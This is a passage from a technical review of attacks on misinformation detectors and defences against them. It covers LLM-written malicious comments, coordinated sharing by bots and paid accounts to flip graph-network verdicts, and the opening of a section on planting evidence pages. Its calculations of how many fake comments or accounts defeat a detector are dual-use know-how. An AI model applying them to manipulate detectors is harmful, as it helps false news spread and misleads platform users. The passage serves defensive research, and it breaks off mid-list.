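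Le and colleagues estimate that if human moderators removed 60% of the malicious comments, the rest could still succeed over 80% of the time. That estimate leaves out the honest comments that moderators would remove by mistake. Moderators as accurate as the workers would delete 42% of honest comments, and an attack ratio of 100% would fall only to 67%. However, moderators can also look at an account's history and at what else arrived at the same time, which should help.

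A filter for bad writing fails against fluent comments because writing quality has little to do with a comment's effect on the detector. Language models now write fluently by default. In CogniDir, a study of comment attacks and defences, Tong and colleagues had three language models write malicious comments. Two annotators checked 540 of them and found 90.6% to be on topic, natural and of the intended type. The researchers also converted the comments into vectors and measured how far each lay from the centre of the genuine ones. On average, the malicious comments were only 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations further out than genuine comments. If the distances in both groups followed a normal curve with the same spread, a distance filter strict enough to remove 16% of genuine comments would catch about 26% of the most distant malicious type, reducing the attack ratio by only about an eighth.

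A text-only filter is even less effective against copied comments. It can't tell them from the originals, so $t$ is close to $u$ and the ratio hardly changes. An attacker who knows the filter can do better still by copying only comments that pass it.

### Checking accounts

A copied comment has the same text as the original but comes from a different account. Le and colleagues suggest letting only users with verified identities comment, or running a system that finds fake accounts and removes them. They tested neither. Both would make it harder for an attacker to comment from additional accounts.

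An attacker's fresh account and an honest newcomer's are hard to tell apart because neither has a history. Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*, measured how much this matters to a detector by training it on older posts from Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, and testing it on newer ones. Of Fakeddit's 1.59 million users, 27% were "cold", meaning they did not appear in the training data. Some of them may have had old accounts, so the figure may overstate how many were new to Reddit.

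Their detector summarises each user's history from the people they have replied to or received replies from. It combines this summary with the text of the user's post or comment, and a graph neural network then passes information along the links between comments and replies. The table gives its accuracy on the test posts, sorted by how many of the people involved the detector already had summaries for. The ranges cover three types of network. In "Plain history", each user without a summary gets the average of the existing summaries.

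| Users known from training | Test posts | Share false | Text only | Plain history | Borrowed history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 31,327 | 26% | 83–86% | 93% | 93% |
| Some, up to half | 63,915 | 21% | 78–83% | 89–90% | 88–89% |
| None | 21,397 | 41% | 66–69% | 63–69% | 72–76% |

User history helped when at least some of the users were known to the detector. When none were, plain history was no better than text alone, and for two of the three networks it was worse. A detector that labelled every post in the last row as true would have been 59% accurate.

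If a platform ignored comments from anyone without a history, 18% of the test posts on Fakeddit would have no usable comments. Those posts were false more often than average, so a platform would particularly want help with them. But most were true, and their authors and commenters would lose their say because they were new. An identity check that newcomers can pass immediately would exclude fewer of them, but would still exclude people who cannot or will not identify themselves.

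Karnam and colleagues propose a gentler remedy, the "borrowed history" in the table. When a newcomer comments, their system finds similar posts in the training data, then similar comments under those posts, and gives the newcomer the average history of the people who wrote those comments. This raised accuracy on posts with only unknown users by 7 to 9 percentage points over plain history.

An attacker might also be able to exploit the method. The newcomer's borrowed history depends on what they write, so an attacker could imitate comments by users whom the detector associates with true news and receive a similar history. Karnam and colleagues designed the method for honest newcomers and tested it on ordinary data, not against attackers who can choose their own apparent history.

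Account checks also don't stop an attacker who takes over established accounts. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EMIF*, list account hijacking among the ways people manipulate discussions, along with adding fake supportive comments and deleting opposing ones. Deletion goes beyond comment injection, but a publisher who moderates their own comment section can delete comments.

### Training on malicious comments

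A detector's operator can train it to withstand malicious comments instead of keeping them away from it. Tong and colleagues first posted a defence of this kind, called AdComment, in October 2025 under the title *Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments*. They later revised it and renamed it CogniDir. The revision corrects an overly favourable result in the first version.

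The method starts with three types of malicious comment, which language models write to fit each article:

- **Fact distortion** adds invented details. Under a health bureau's report of no new respiratory cases, such a comment claims to know of a hidden case count.
- **Logical confusion** draws a bad inference. It might argue that the bureau's advice to wear masks proves that the report is false.
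- **Emotional manipulation** uses fear or conspiracy, for example a rumour from a friend that the hospital is concealing deaths.

In the first version's tests, the emotional comments were the most effective and the factual ones the least.

The detector trains on articles with these comments attached, while the articles keep their correct labels. After each round, Tong and colleagues test it on each type separately and adjust the mixture. For type $j$, let $a_j$ be the detector's accuracy and $q_j$ its typical confidence in the correct label, calculated as a geometric mean. The vulnerability score is

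$$s_j = -a_j \log q_j - (1 - a_j)\log(1 - q_j)$$

and the type's share of the malicious comments in the next round is

$$\bar{p}_j = \frac{s_j + 1}{\sum_k (s_k + 1)}$$

Adding 1 to each score keeps every type in training and makes the shares more equal. In the first version, the detector's early accuracy on the three types was 82%, 69% and 59%. If its typical confidence matched its accuracy, the scores would be about 0.47, 0.62 and 0.68, and the shares 31%, 34% and 35%. With a budget of six comments per article, rounding to whole numbers gives two of each type, the same as with no adjustment, and the scores would have to differ much more to change the mixture.

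The score can also fall when a detector does very badly. It is 0.69 when accuracy and confidence are both 0.5, but only 0.50 when both are 0.2. A type that fools the detector most of the time can therefore get less training than one that fools it half the time. This may not have happened in the experiments, where average accuracy on every type started above 0.5.

The first version used a steeper formula that exaggerated differences between comment types. Removing the adjustment from that version reduced its F1 by 40% on average, more than removing any one type did. That result doesn't carry over to the gentler formula in CogniDir.

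The next table gives macro-F1 scores from the revised study, averaged over three training runs. It compares CogniDir with GenFEND. Tong and colleagues also applied robust training to GenFEND. "After training" is the score on the same attacked articles once the detector has trained on malicious comments. Weibo is a Chinese social media platform, and RumourEval-19 is in English.

| Dataset | Test articles | Detector | Before attack | Under attack | After training |
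|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 182 | GenFEND | 0.921 | 0.577 | 0.862 |
| Weibo16 | 182 | CogniDir | 0.954 | 0.789 | 0.943 |
| Weibo20 | 296 | GenFEND | 0.889 | 0.642 | 0.761 |
| Weibo20 | 296 | CogniDir | 0.934 | 0.729 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 | 55 | GenFEND | 0.662 | 0.457 | 0.603 |
| RumourEval-19 | 55 | CogniDir | 0.823 | 0.549 | 0.810 |

Adversarial training recovered most of the loss in nearly every case, and it helped both detectors, so the benefit doesn't depend on CogniDir's design. These three scores don't show whether it made the detectors worse on articles with only honest comments, which is its usual drawback.

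The test sets are small. RumourEval-19 has 55 test articles, so one article changes accuracy by almost two percentage points, and an accuracy of 82% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Only 16 of the test articles were false in the first version's split. Repeating the training three times measures how much the results depend on chance during training, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the small test set.

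How the comments were produced matters even more. In the first version, a single language model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote the malicious comments for both training and testing. The trained detector scored 0.924 on the attacked RumourEval-19 articles, up from 0.730 before any attack. An attack shouldn't improve a detector's score, and in the revision Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may have learned to recognise Qwen's writing. When they used a mixture of three language models instead, the score under attack fell to 0.812, just below the revised detector's 0.822 before the attack.

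Recognising who wrote a comment could help a detector judge the article. In the first version, the instructions tell the language model to choose a direction in which to mislead, such as making real news look false. A malicious comment will then usually push towards "false" under a true article and towards "real" under a false one. A detector that can spot these comments can treat them as evidence for the opposite label. This might be why CogniDir still scores slightly higher on Weibo20 under attack than before it, though the difference is small enough to be chance. If the detector does work this way, an attacker could mislead it by posting an obviously malicious comment that pushes towards the correct label.

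Mixing three generators makes it harder for the detector to learn one model's patterns, but the detector still trains on comments from all three. Tong and colleagues did not exhaustively test language models that were absent from training. They also fixed the generators' instructions in advance and did not select them by how well the comments worked, so the generators had no feedback from a detector. The results above don't cover an attacker who trains a generator like MALCOM against a copy of the robust detector.

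The attack also used an unusually high share of malicious comments. In the first version's main test, three to five of each article's six comments were malicious, an attack ratio of 100% to 500%. A commenter could reach this ratio on a new article, or against a detector that reads only six comments, but not on an article where the detector reads dozens of honest ones. The losses under attack are therefore probably larger than they would be on an article with many honest comments.

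### Limiting each comment's influence

Training can make a detector less sensitive to the malicious comments it was trained on, but may not limit the effect of other comments. Another approach is to limit how much any one comment can change the verdict, regardless of its content.

*SINCon* (2025) studies detectors that treat a post and the replies and reposts below it as a tree. It finds that some messages in the tree influence the prediction far more than others, which an attacker can exploit. *SINCon* adds a training penalty that makes the influence of different messages more similar, and tests the result on Twitter and Weibo data against malicious messages from a language model. The penalty encourages equal influence but doesn't strictly limit how much influence a message can have, so the number of comments needed to change a verdict still has to be measured experimentally.

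Arithmetic can set a maximum for simpler detectors. Take the averaging detector from the previous section, where positive scores mean "false" and negative ones "real", but leave out the article's own score. An article has $n$ honest comments with an average score of $s > 0$, so the detector correctly calls it false. The attacker adds $k$ comments, and the detector limits every score to the range from $-B$ to $B$. In the worst case, each malicious comment scores $-B$, and the average becomes

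$$\frac{ns - kB}{n + k}$$

Suppose $n$ honest comments have an average score of $s$, and an attacker adds $k$ malicious comments that each score $-B$, where $B$ is the limit on a comment's score. The verdict flips when the overall average becomes negative, which happens when $kB > ns$. With 20 honest comments, an average score of 0.3 and a limit of 1, the honest scores total 6, so six malicious comments bring the average to zero and a seventh flips the verdict. The same calculation with the signs reversed applies to demotion.

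The guarantee depends on $B$, because without a limit one comment with a score of −6.1 would be enough. But a tighter limit doesn't always give more protection, because it also applies to honest comments. Suppose the average of 0.3 comes from six comments that score 1 and 14 that score 0. Lowering the limit to 0.5 halves both the honest total, to 3, and each malicious score, so the attacker still needs seven comments. In general, $n$ honest comments can total at most $nB$, so an attacker who can write comments that score $-B$ never needs more than $n + 1$ of them.

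Real detectors rarely fit this model exactly. Karnam and colleagues' detector averages its comments only after each comment has affected its neighbours in the graph network. If a network processes the average further, a small shift in the average may cause a large change in the verdict. In dEFEND, one comment can change how much weight the others get. Limiting scores at the end is not enough to give any of these detectors the guarantee.

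Voting gives a guarantee that holds however complicated the detector is. The platform divides the comments into separate groups, runs the detector on the article with each group on its own, and takes the majority verdict. One injected comment belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. A changed vote takes one from the winning side and gives one to the losing side, which narrows the gap by two. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the winning and losing labels, $k$ injected comments cannot reverse the verdict as long as

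$$v_1 - v_2 > 2k$$

If 11 groups vote 9 to 2, three malicious comments could at worst make the vote 6 to 5, leaving the verdict unchanged, while a fourth could make it 5 to 6 and reverse the verdict. Existing comments must stay in their groups when someone adds a new one, or a single addition could change every group. Assigning each comment to a group by a code computed from its text would avoid this. The attacker may be able to choose which group a comment lands in, but the guarantee holds even for the worst choice.

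The idea comes from a defence for training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide a training set into separate parts, train one classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. Each training example that an attacker inserts or deletes can affect only one part. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the same scheme, using a hash function (a fixed calculation) to assign each example to a part and a set rule to break ties. There seems to be no published test of such a vote on comments, so the 9 to 2 example is only an illustration.

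Levine and Feizi's results suggest that this defence would struggle when an article has few comments. They could guarantee at least half of the test verdicts against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that are much harder to classify. Dividing the data works when each part still contains enough for a good decision. A training set can have tens of thousands of examples, while the GossipCop articles that Le and colleagues used averaged about 24 comments and the PHEME items about 10. If each group needs four comments to give a sensible verdict, 24 comments make six groups, and even a unanimous vote withstands only two malicious comments. If 10 comments were spread at random over 11 groups, about four groups would be empty on average, and a malicious comment placed in one of them would be the only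 comment in that group.

The averaging rule has the same weakness. With five honest comments and the same average score of 0.3, the honest total is 1.5, so two malicious comments flip the verdict. The guarantees are therefore almost worthless soon after an article is published, when it has few comments. Waiting for more comments strengthens them but gives a false story more time to spread.

These defences are weaker if the detector reads only a fixed number of comments, such as the first ten or the latest ten. Each malicious comment that gets in then pushes an honest one out, so an attacker who can only add comments to the page can still remove honest ones from the detector's input. In the voting scheme, this can change two votes, one in the group that loses a comment and one in the group that gains one. The gap then has to exceed $4k$, so a 9 to 2 vote is safe against only one malicious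 comment. In the averaging example, if the displaced comments have the average score, five malicious comments are enough instead of seven.

All of these guarantees are limited to a certain number of malicious comments, so they mean little if the attacker can post as many as they like. A platform could put all comments from one account in the same voting group, or count only one comment per account in an average, so that $k$ becomes the number of accounts. This helps only if accounts are hard to get. Someone with 50 accounts can reverse any vote among 11 groups if their comments fool the detector, so the platform has to limit accounts through the checks described above.

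Giving new accounts less weight is a compromise between accepting and excluding them. In the averaging example, suppose half of the 20 honest comments come from newcomers, and the platform gives newcomers a quarter of the normal weight. The honest total falls from 6 to 3.75. An attacker with only new accounts now needs 16 comments instead of seven, because each counts for a quarter, while an attacker with established accounts needs only four. Discounting newcomers therefore hinders attackers who register new accounts but helps those who buy or hijack old ones, because it also reduces the weight of honest newcomers' comments.

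### Ignoring comments

A detector that doesn't read comments is immune to comment injection, but it can't use the information in honest comments. Estimates of how much that information helps detection vary widely.

Dong and colleagues measured how much comments contribute to the accuracy of EMIF, a detector that reads the article, its comments and related news. They tested it on COVID-19 stories that fact-checkers had labelled, with an average of about 67 comments each. Removing the comments cut accuracy from 83.8% to 62.9%, while removing the related news cut it only to 78.3%.

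Part of that loss probably comes from how they built EMIF. When they kept the comments but removed the co-attention layer that matches them with the article, accuracy fell even lower, to 58.5%. A detector designed to work without comments may do better than one designed around comments that then loses them. Another detector in the same comparison, which Dong and colleagues describe as relying on the news content, reached 74.2%. On that figure, giving up comments would lower accuracy by about 10 percentage points instead of 21.

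Language models that judge articles without training seem to gain less from comments. Karnam and colleagues tested three on Fakeddit, where adding comments raised accuracy from 63% to 73% for Llama, from 60% to 65% for Qwen and from 61% to 64% for GPT-OSS. Macro-F1 rose by 4 points at most and fell slightly for GPT-OSS.

Malicious comments can greatly lower the scores of untrained language models. In the revised CogniDir study, an untrained Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.831 on Weibo16 with the original comments and 0.282 with malicious ones. When Tong and colleagues removed the randomness from its answers, its score fell from 0.805 to 0.495. Karnam and colleagues tested different models and datasets, so the gain in their tests and the loss here are not directly comparable. Still, an operator who uses an untrained language model as the judge has good reason to measure how much comments help before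 showing them to it.

About 40% of the text posts in Fakeddit had no text comments, so any detector for such a platform needs a way to judge posts without them. The detector could also use that method as a defence, ignoring comments on every post or only where an attack seems likely.

A detector that ignores comments can still use the way a story spreads. *A Kernel of Truth* (2020) predicts whether a Twitter rumour is true from its pattern of spread, without using text or information about who the users are. It argues that an attacker would have to influence many honest users to change that pattern. The paper could not test this claim thoroughly with the data available, and an attacker who controls enough accounts might be able to change the pattern without influencing honest users.

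## Accounts that can only share posts

An attacker with enough accounts can change the record of who shared what without writing any text. The attacker can only add shares, so the attack works only if the added shares change the detector's verdict.

Detectors use an account's sharing record because most accounts are consistent in what they share. In *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) calculated what fraction of each account's shares were of false news, for accounts with at least three shares in the PolitiFact and GossipCop collections. For most accounts, the fraction was close to 0 or 1.

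### How a graph network judges an item

Most detectors of this kind are graph neural networks. The graph has one point for each account and each post, and a link wherever an account has shared a post. Every point starts with a vector. In the experiments below, a post's vector usually comes from the words of the news item and an account's vector from its earlier posts. The network then updates each vector using those of its neighbours:

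$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(h_v^{(l-1)} \oplus \text{AGG}\big\{h_u^{(l-1)} : (u,v) \in E\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of point $v$ after $l$ rounds, and $E$ is the set of links. AGG combines the neighbours' vectors into one, $\oplus$ joins the result to the point's own vector, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. After one round, a post's vector contains information about the accounts that shared it. After two rounds, it also contains information about the other posts those accounts shared. A final classifier converts the vector into a probability that the post is false.

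The experiments mainly use three types of network, which differ in how they combine neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a weighted average, with weights that depend only on how many links each point has. GraphSAGE usually averages the neighbours too, but keeps the post's own vector separate from that average. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

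A small example with single numbers instead of vectors shows what an attacker can do. Suppose every post has a suspicion score based only on its text, from 0 (looks real) to 1 (looks false). An account's score is the average score of all the posts it has shared. The detector averages a post's text score with the mean score of the accounts that shared it, and labels the post false if the result is above 0.5.

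A carefully worded false item has a text score of 0.4. Accounts A and B have shared it, and each has also shared three posts that score 0.8, so each account scores (0.4 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.7. Account C has shared nine real posts that score 0.1. If C shares the false item too, C's score becomes (9 × 0.1 + 0.4)/10 = 0.13.

| Situation | Scores of the sharers | Their mean | Detector's result | Verdict |
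|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | False |
| C shares the item | 0.70, 0.70, 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.46 | Real |
| A shares three more real posts | 0.44, 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.49 | Real |

The attack is direct when C shares the item. An attacker who controls A instead can attack indirectly by sharing more real news from A to improve its record. The detector then classifies the item as real even though no new account has shared it, so a platform that monitored only the item's list of sharers would miss the attack.

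In this example, the item is harder to attack when more accounts have shared it. A direct attack needs five accounts like C if the item has 20 sharers like A and B, and 43 if it has 200.

### Bots, part-automated accounts and paid workers

Wang, Dou and colleagues tested both kinds of attack in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*. They believe their work was the first to attack graph-based fake news detectors. Their attacker can add shares but not delete any, because a platform may keep the record of a share after the user has removed it. The attacker also can't alter the detector's training data.

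The attacker controls three groups of accounts. Bots are cheap and plentiful but have almost no history. "Cyborgs" are accounts that people registered and software partly runs. Paid workers have the most credible histories and cost the most.

| Group | Accounts that stand in for it | Number on PolitiFact | Number on GossipCop | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | One recorded share | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
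| Cyborgs | More than 10 shares | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Paid workers | More than 20 shares, all of real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

The stand-ins are Twitter accounts from the datasets, chosen at random within these limits. The experiment therefore assumes that an attacker can buy or build accounts whose histories look like those of ordinary users. It doesn't test whether a platform would detect accounts built for the purpose.

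A program learns which account should share which post. It practises on a surrogate detector with the same type of network as the target. After the three groups have used up their budgets, all of them receive the same reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the surrogate misjudges the target post} \\ -1 & \text{if it judges the post correctly} \end{cases}$$

Each group learns its own function $Q$, which estimates the long-term value of adding a particular link. If $s_t$ is the graph after $t$ steps and $a_t$ is the link the group adds, the best such function satisfies

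$$Q(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The learned policy is to add the link with the highest estimated value. A central controller then combines the three groups' choices in fixed proportions.

The main experiment tested indirect attacks, which Wang and colleagues consider more realistic because they are harder to notice. The table shows the share of target posts that the detector misjudged after each attack. "Random shares" links the same controlled accounts to target posts at random. "New accounts" adds 15 artificial accounts and links them to the targets.

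| Dataset and network | False news: random shares | False news: new accounts | False news: learned attack | Real news: random shares | Real news: new accounts | Real news: learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, GCN | 45% | 48% | 92% | 33% | 38% | 31% |
| PolitiFact, GraphSAGE | 13% | 14% | 28% | 15% | 15% | 19% |
| PolitiFact, GAT | 14% | 12% | 33% | 11% | 13% | 22% |
| GossipCop, GCN | 28% | 32% | 64% | 22% | 23% | 89% |
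| GossipCop, GraphSAGE | 25% | 22% | 36% | 14% | 16% | 28% |
| GossipCop, GAT | 6% | 12% | 21% | 8% | 12% | 18% |

The learned attack clearly worked against GCN, except for demotion on PolitiFact, where random sharing did slightly better. Random sharing alone made GCN misclassify 45% of the false PolitiFact posts. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that traces this weakness to GCN's weighted average, which a few unusual neighbours can shift.

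The results for the other two networks are harder to interpret because the success rates include posts that the detector had misjudged before the attack. GraphSAGE misjudged about 20% of PolitiFact posts with no attack, so the 19% success rate on real news may mean that the attack had no effect. Wang and colleagues also report that the attack on GAT succeeded more often on false PolitiFact posts near the detector's threshold, with 33% success on those scored between 0.5 and 0.7 and 18% on the others. The 33% matches the figure in the main results, so it is unclear whether those results cover all the targets.

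The paid workers' role in the indirect attacks is also unclear. An indirect attack requires an account that has already shared the target, but the accounts standing in for the workers had shared only real news. They could hardly have shared a false target except as part of the attack, which would make the attack partly direct.

In a separate comparison, accounts that had shared mostly real news attacked false posts with fewer than 10 shares. Direct attacks beat indirect ones against GAT, by 82% on PolitiFact and 148% on GossipCop, but indirect attacks did better against GCN and GraphSAGE. A trained network can therefore respond differently from the simple average in the example, where a direct share has the larger effect.

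Widely shared posts were much harder to attack. With 10 paid workers on PolitiFact, the success rate against false posts was 16% to 30% for those with fewer than 10 shares, depending on the network, and 3% to 6% for those with 100 or more. With 50 workers on GossipCop, the corresponding rates were 14% to 25% and 2% to 5%. Part of this difference may have existed before the attack, since a detector has more data when many people have shared a post. Separating the two effects would require the error rates before the attack.

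### What the attacker has to know

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the type of network and can see the whole graph, including every post's label and the vector of every account and post. They argue that social media data is public and that an attacker can infer the rest.

The labels are probably the easiest information for an attacker to get. The author of a false story knows that it is false, and an attacker who needs real news to share can take it from an established newspaper. The graph is harder to get. The GossipCop graph has about 566,000 accounts and 3.1 million shares. A real platform would have far more, including shares by private accounts, which an outsider can't see.

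The experiment also used the finished record of who shared each post, but a real attacker would have to choose accounts while the story was still spreading, without knowing who would share it next. When Kim and colleagues trained existing graph detectors only on data from before a cut-off date and tested them on later news, F1 fell by up to 8.6 percentage points. A surrogate trained on old shares would have the same problem, so it may predict the live detector's behavior less well than the experiments suggest.

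The surrogate also favours the attack. Wang and colleagues report the accuracy of their surrogates but don't describe separately trained targets, so the success rates may come from the same detectors the attack was developed on, in which case they don't measure how well it transfers to others.

### Attacking without knowing how the detector builds its graph

Different detectors can build different graphs from the same shares. Some link accounts to posts, as above, while others link two posts if the same people shared both. Others represent each item's spread as a tree, with the original news at the root and the shares as branches.

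Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*, designed an attack called GAFSI for this situation. It adds simulated shares to the raw record, so they enter whatever graph the detector builds. GAFSI works in three steps:

1. **Choose the accounts.** GAFSI trains one surrogate on trees and another on the graph of accounts and posts. It keeps the accounts that look most useful on the tree, then picks those whose link to the target would most affect the other surrogate.
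2. **Choose what each account shares.** An account can share the original news or someone else's share of it, which puts the new share at a different place in the tree.
3. **Choose the accompanying text.** GAFSI copies text from an existing post that pushes a third surrogate towards the wrong answer.

The attacker may at most double an item's shares. Zhu and colleagues report errors before and after the attack. The table shows the proportion of false posts that each detector missed.

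| Graph and detector | PolitiFact: before | PolitiFact: random shares | PolitiFact: GAFSI | GossipCop: before | GossipCop: random shares | GossipCop: GAFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and posts, GCN | 20% | 16% | 100% | 2% | 1% | 57% |
| Accounts and posts, GraphSAGE | 27% | 30% | 85% | 10% | 9% | 92% |
| Accounts and posts, GAT | 21% | 24% | 70% | 4% | 5% | 23% |
| Posts with shared audiences, DECOR | 18% | 31% | 92% | 7% | 6% | 78% |
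| Tree, UPFD with GCN | 26% | 29% | 98% | 2% | 2% | 85% |
| Tree, UPFD with GAT | 27% | 26% | 48% | 2% | 3% | 75% |
| Two-way tree, BiGCN | 21% | 22% | 91% | 4% | 5% | 63% |

In most cases, random shares barely changed the detectors' errors, even though they doubled the number of shares. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from the choice of accounts and what they share. Demotion also worked, with every detector except DECOR misjudging between 48% and 100% of real posts after the attack.

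Wang and colleagues had considered trees impractical to attack because the attacker would need many accounts and simple statistics would expose them. Zhu and colleagues showed that trees are vulnerable, but their budget doesn't answer that objection, because it allows 1,000 new shares, each from a different account, on a post that already has 1,000. They also don't say how many accounts the attacker can choose from. An attack is much easier with the best 50 accounts from a dataset of several hundred thousand than with 50 the attacker already owns.

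As in the MALCOM experiments, the surrogates also appear to learn from the same training articles as the target.

Part of GAFSI's success depends on being able to add text to shares. BiGCN's input includes the text that accompanies each share. In a separate test on PolitiFact, shares with no text, which are all that a share-only account can produce, raised BiGCN's error rate from 12% to just 14%, while shares with carefully chosen text raised it to 91%. Detectors that describe each sharer by their earlier posts don't use the new text, so against them the attack's effect comes from the choice of accounts and links.

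*A Survey of Datasets for Information Diffusion Tasks* (2024) lists another attack from the same year, *Bots Shield Fake News* by Lanjun Wang and colleagues. It also targets detectors that rely on user engagement, using bots to help false news get past them.

### A newer attack and inconsistent results

In *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, Zeng, Peng and Li (2025) extended the earlier work with an attack called SI2AF. SI2AF looks for communities of accounts and posts that often appear together. Its accounts then share the target post, real posts from the same community, or other false posts from it. Sharing other false posts gives the program more feedback, because it also earns a partial reward for changing the verdicts on them. An attacker who trained the program this way would need the detector's verdicts repeatedly, which a platform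 is unlikely to provide.

SI2AF used the same numbers of accounts as Wang and colleagues did. It was the strongest attack in every comparison Zeng and colleagues ran. On false GossipCop posts, it succeeded 90% of the time against GAT and 87% against GCN, but only 21% against GraphSAGE.

SI2AF also weakened less on popular posts than Wang and colleagues' attack did. Against GraphSAGE on PolitiFact, its success rate was 44% on false posts with fewer than 10 shares and 35% on those with 100 or more. Wang and colleagues' figures for the same network and dataset were 21% and 3%, but their test used only 10 accounts, whereas SI2AF normally had 170. Widely shared posts are therefore harder to attack, but attacks on them can still succeed.

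Both later studies reran Wang and colleagues' attack, and the results differ so much that no single success rate is reliable. The table gives the rates for false news.

| Dataset and network | Wang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, GCN | 92% | 97% | 21% |
| PolitiFact, GraphSAGE | 28% | 56% | 35% |
| PolitiFact, GAT | 33% | 43% | 30% |
| GossipCop, GCN | 64% | 63% | 78% |
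| GossipCop, GraphSAGE | 36% | 31% | 13% |
| GossipCop, GAT | 21% | 21% | 80% |

Some of the variation comes from the set-up. Zhu and colleagues adapted the attack to link accounts directly to the target and gave it a budget that grew with the item's popularity. But Zeng and colleagues used the same numbers of accounts as the original study and still got 21% where Wang and colleagues got 92%. The trained detectors may also differ between studies, even when they share a name. GCN looks like the weakest network in the original study but the strongest of the three on PolitiFact in the newest one, so an operator can't rely on the type of network as a defence.

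### Defences that researchers have tested

Two defences have been tested against these attacks. One is adversarial training, in which Zeng and colleagues added SI2AF's shares to the graph and retrained their five detectors on it with the correct labels. Before any attack, the detectors gave false GossipCop posts an average probability of 84% to 93% of being false. After retraining, the average was 54% to 62% under SI2AF and 58% to 76% under three other attacks. Retraining reduced the damage by about 42% on average.

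This is a modest improvement. With a threshold of 50%, an average of 54% means many false posts could still pass. Zeng and colleagues also don't describe testing the retrained detectors on posts not used in the retraining, or against an attacker who trains a new policy on them. The detectors may have learned to handle only the added shares used in retraining.

The other tested defence, Wu and Hooi's *DECOR* (2023), corrects for how active accounts and posts are. It works on a graph that links two posts if some of the same accounts shared both. Wu and Hooi found that misleading links in this graph follow patterns in how many links each post has and how many sharers the two posts have in common. DECOR uses these two quantities to learn an adjustment for each link, giving misleading links less weight.

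Wu and Hooi designed DECOR's correction to remove noise that arises naturally in the data, and GAFSI got past it for false news. DECOR missed 18% of false PolitiFact posts before the attack and 92% after it. It did better on real news. After the attack, it flagged 37% of real PolitiFact posts and 24% of real GossipCop posts, up from 10% and 4%, while GCN on the graph of accounts and posts flagged at least 95% of both. The two detectors use different graphs, so DECOR's resistance to demotion may come from linking posts by audience rather than from the correction. Testing DECOR's graph without the correction would show which is responsible.

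### Defences that remain proposals

Kim and colleagues instead used the timing of shares to identify misleading links. People who share a story within minutes are especially likely to stick to either real or false news, so late shares more often connect a real post with a false one. Their detector, DAWN, gives less weight to links that depend on late shares. Trained only on past data, it was 91.9% accurate on PolitiFact and 93.7% on GossipCop, compared with 87.4% and 88.1% for DECOR.

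The study tested DAWN on ordinary data, without an attacker. Attackers control when their own accounts share, and software can easily share a post within the deadlines that worked in the study (30 minutes for PolitiFact and five for GossipCop). The publisher of a false story can have accounts ready before publishing it. DAWN might even help such an attacker, because it gives early shares more influence than late ones.

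Wang and colleagues suggest robust networks, which combine neighbours in ways that a few unusual ones can't easily distort, but they didn't test any. One such way is to take the median. In the small example, A, B and C score 0.70, 0.70 and 0.13, so the median is 0.70 and the direct attack fails. But if the attacker adds a second account like C, half the sharers belong to the attacker, the median drops to about 0.42, and the item passes. GAFSI's budget allows exactly that many accounts. A median would therefore be more useful against attackers with far fewer accounts than the item has honest sharers.

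The voting scheme described for comments could also work here if the platform divided accounts into groups and built a separate graph from each group's shares. It would cover both direct and indirect attacks if the attacker hadn't affected training. But it would again be weakest on new posts, whose classification these attacks change most easily.

A simpler way to make indirect attacks harder would be to judge each account only by what it had shared before the item. In the example, the detector would then ignore A's three later shares of real news. An attacker could still build up a good record, but would have to do so before the account shared the item.

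Anomaly detection, another of Wang and colleagues' suggestions, looks for accounts or links that don't fit the usual pattern. Since most accounts share mainly real or mainly false news, one that mixes them stands out. But the platform doesn't yet know whether a new item is false, so when an account that has shared 20 real stories shares a false one, it can't tell that the link is unusual. Anomaly detection is more promising when many such accounts act together, for example by sharing the same obscure item within an hour.

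Wang and colleagues also recommend, but didn't test, monitoring the wider activity of accounts that have shared a suspicious item, including those with good records, because the indirect attack leaves its traces on other posts. *Misinformation Detection and Adversarial Attack Cost Analysis in Directional Social Networks* (Shao, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes FADE, a system that looks for groups of accounts whose collective behaviour suggests that they are fake. FADE predates the sharing attacks described here. Paid workers would be difficult for FADE or an identity check to detect, because they are real people with real histories.

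Programs that detect fake accounts can also be attacked. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, describes one attack that changes an account's visible numbers, such as followers, posts and active days, without changing any links in the network. Another adds one specially designed account next to a fake one so that both escape detection. A platform that removes suspicious accounts before its misinformation detector reads the sharing record would have to test both programs against the same attacker.

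## Attackers who control the evidence or the training data

Some detectors look up evidence before they judge a claim. Much of that evidence comes from web pages that neither the platform nor the article's publisher controls. An attacker who gets a page into that evidence may change the verdict without altering the article, its comments or its shares. An attacker can also act earlier, by tampering with the examples the detector learns from.

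### How a planted page reaches the verdict

A detector that reads evidence usually works in four steps:

1. **Query.** The detector turns the claim into one or more searches.
2. **Retrieval.** A search engine, or a search over a stored collection, returns pages that resemble the query.
3. **Selection.** The detector keeps the few passages that look most relevant, often five.
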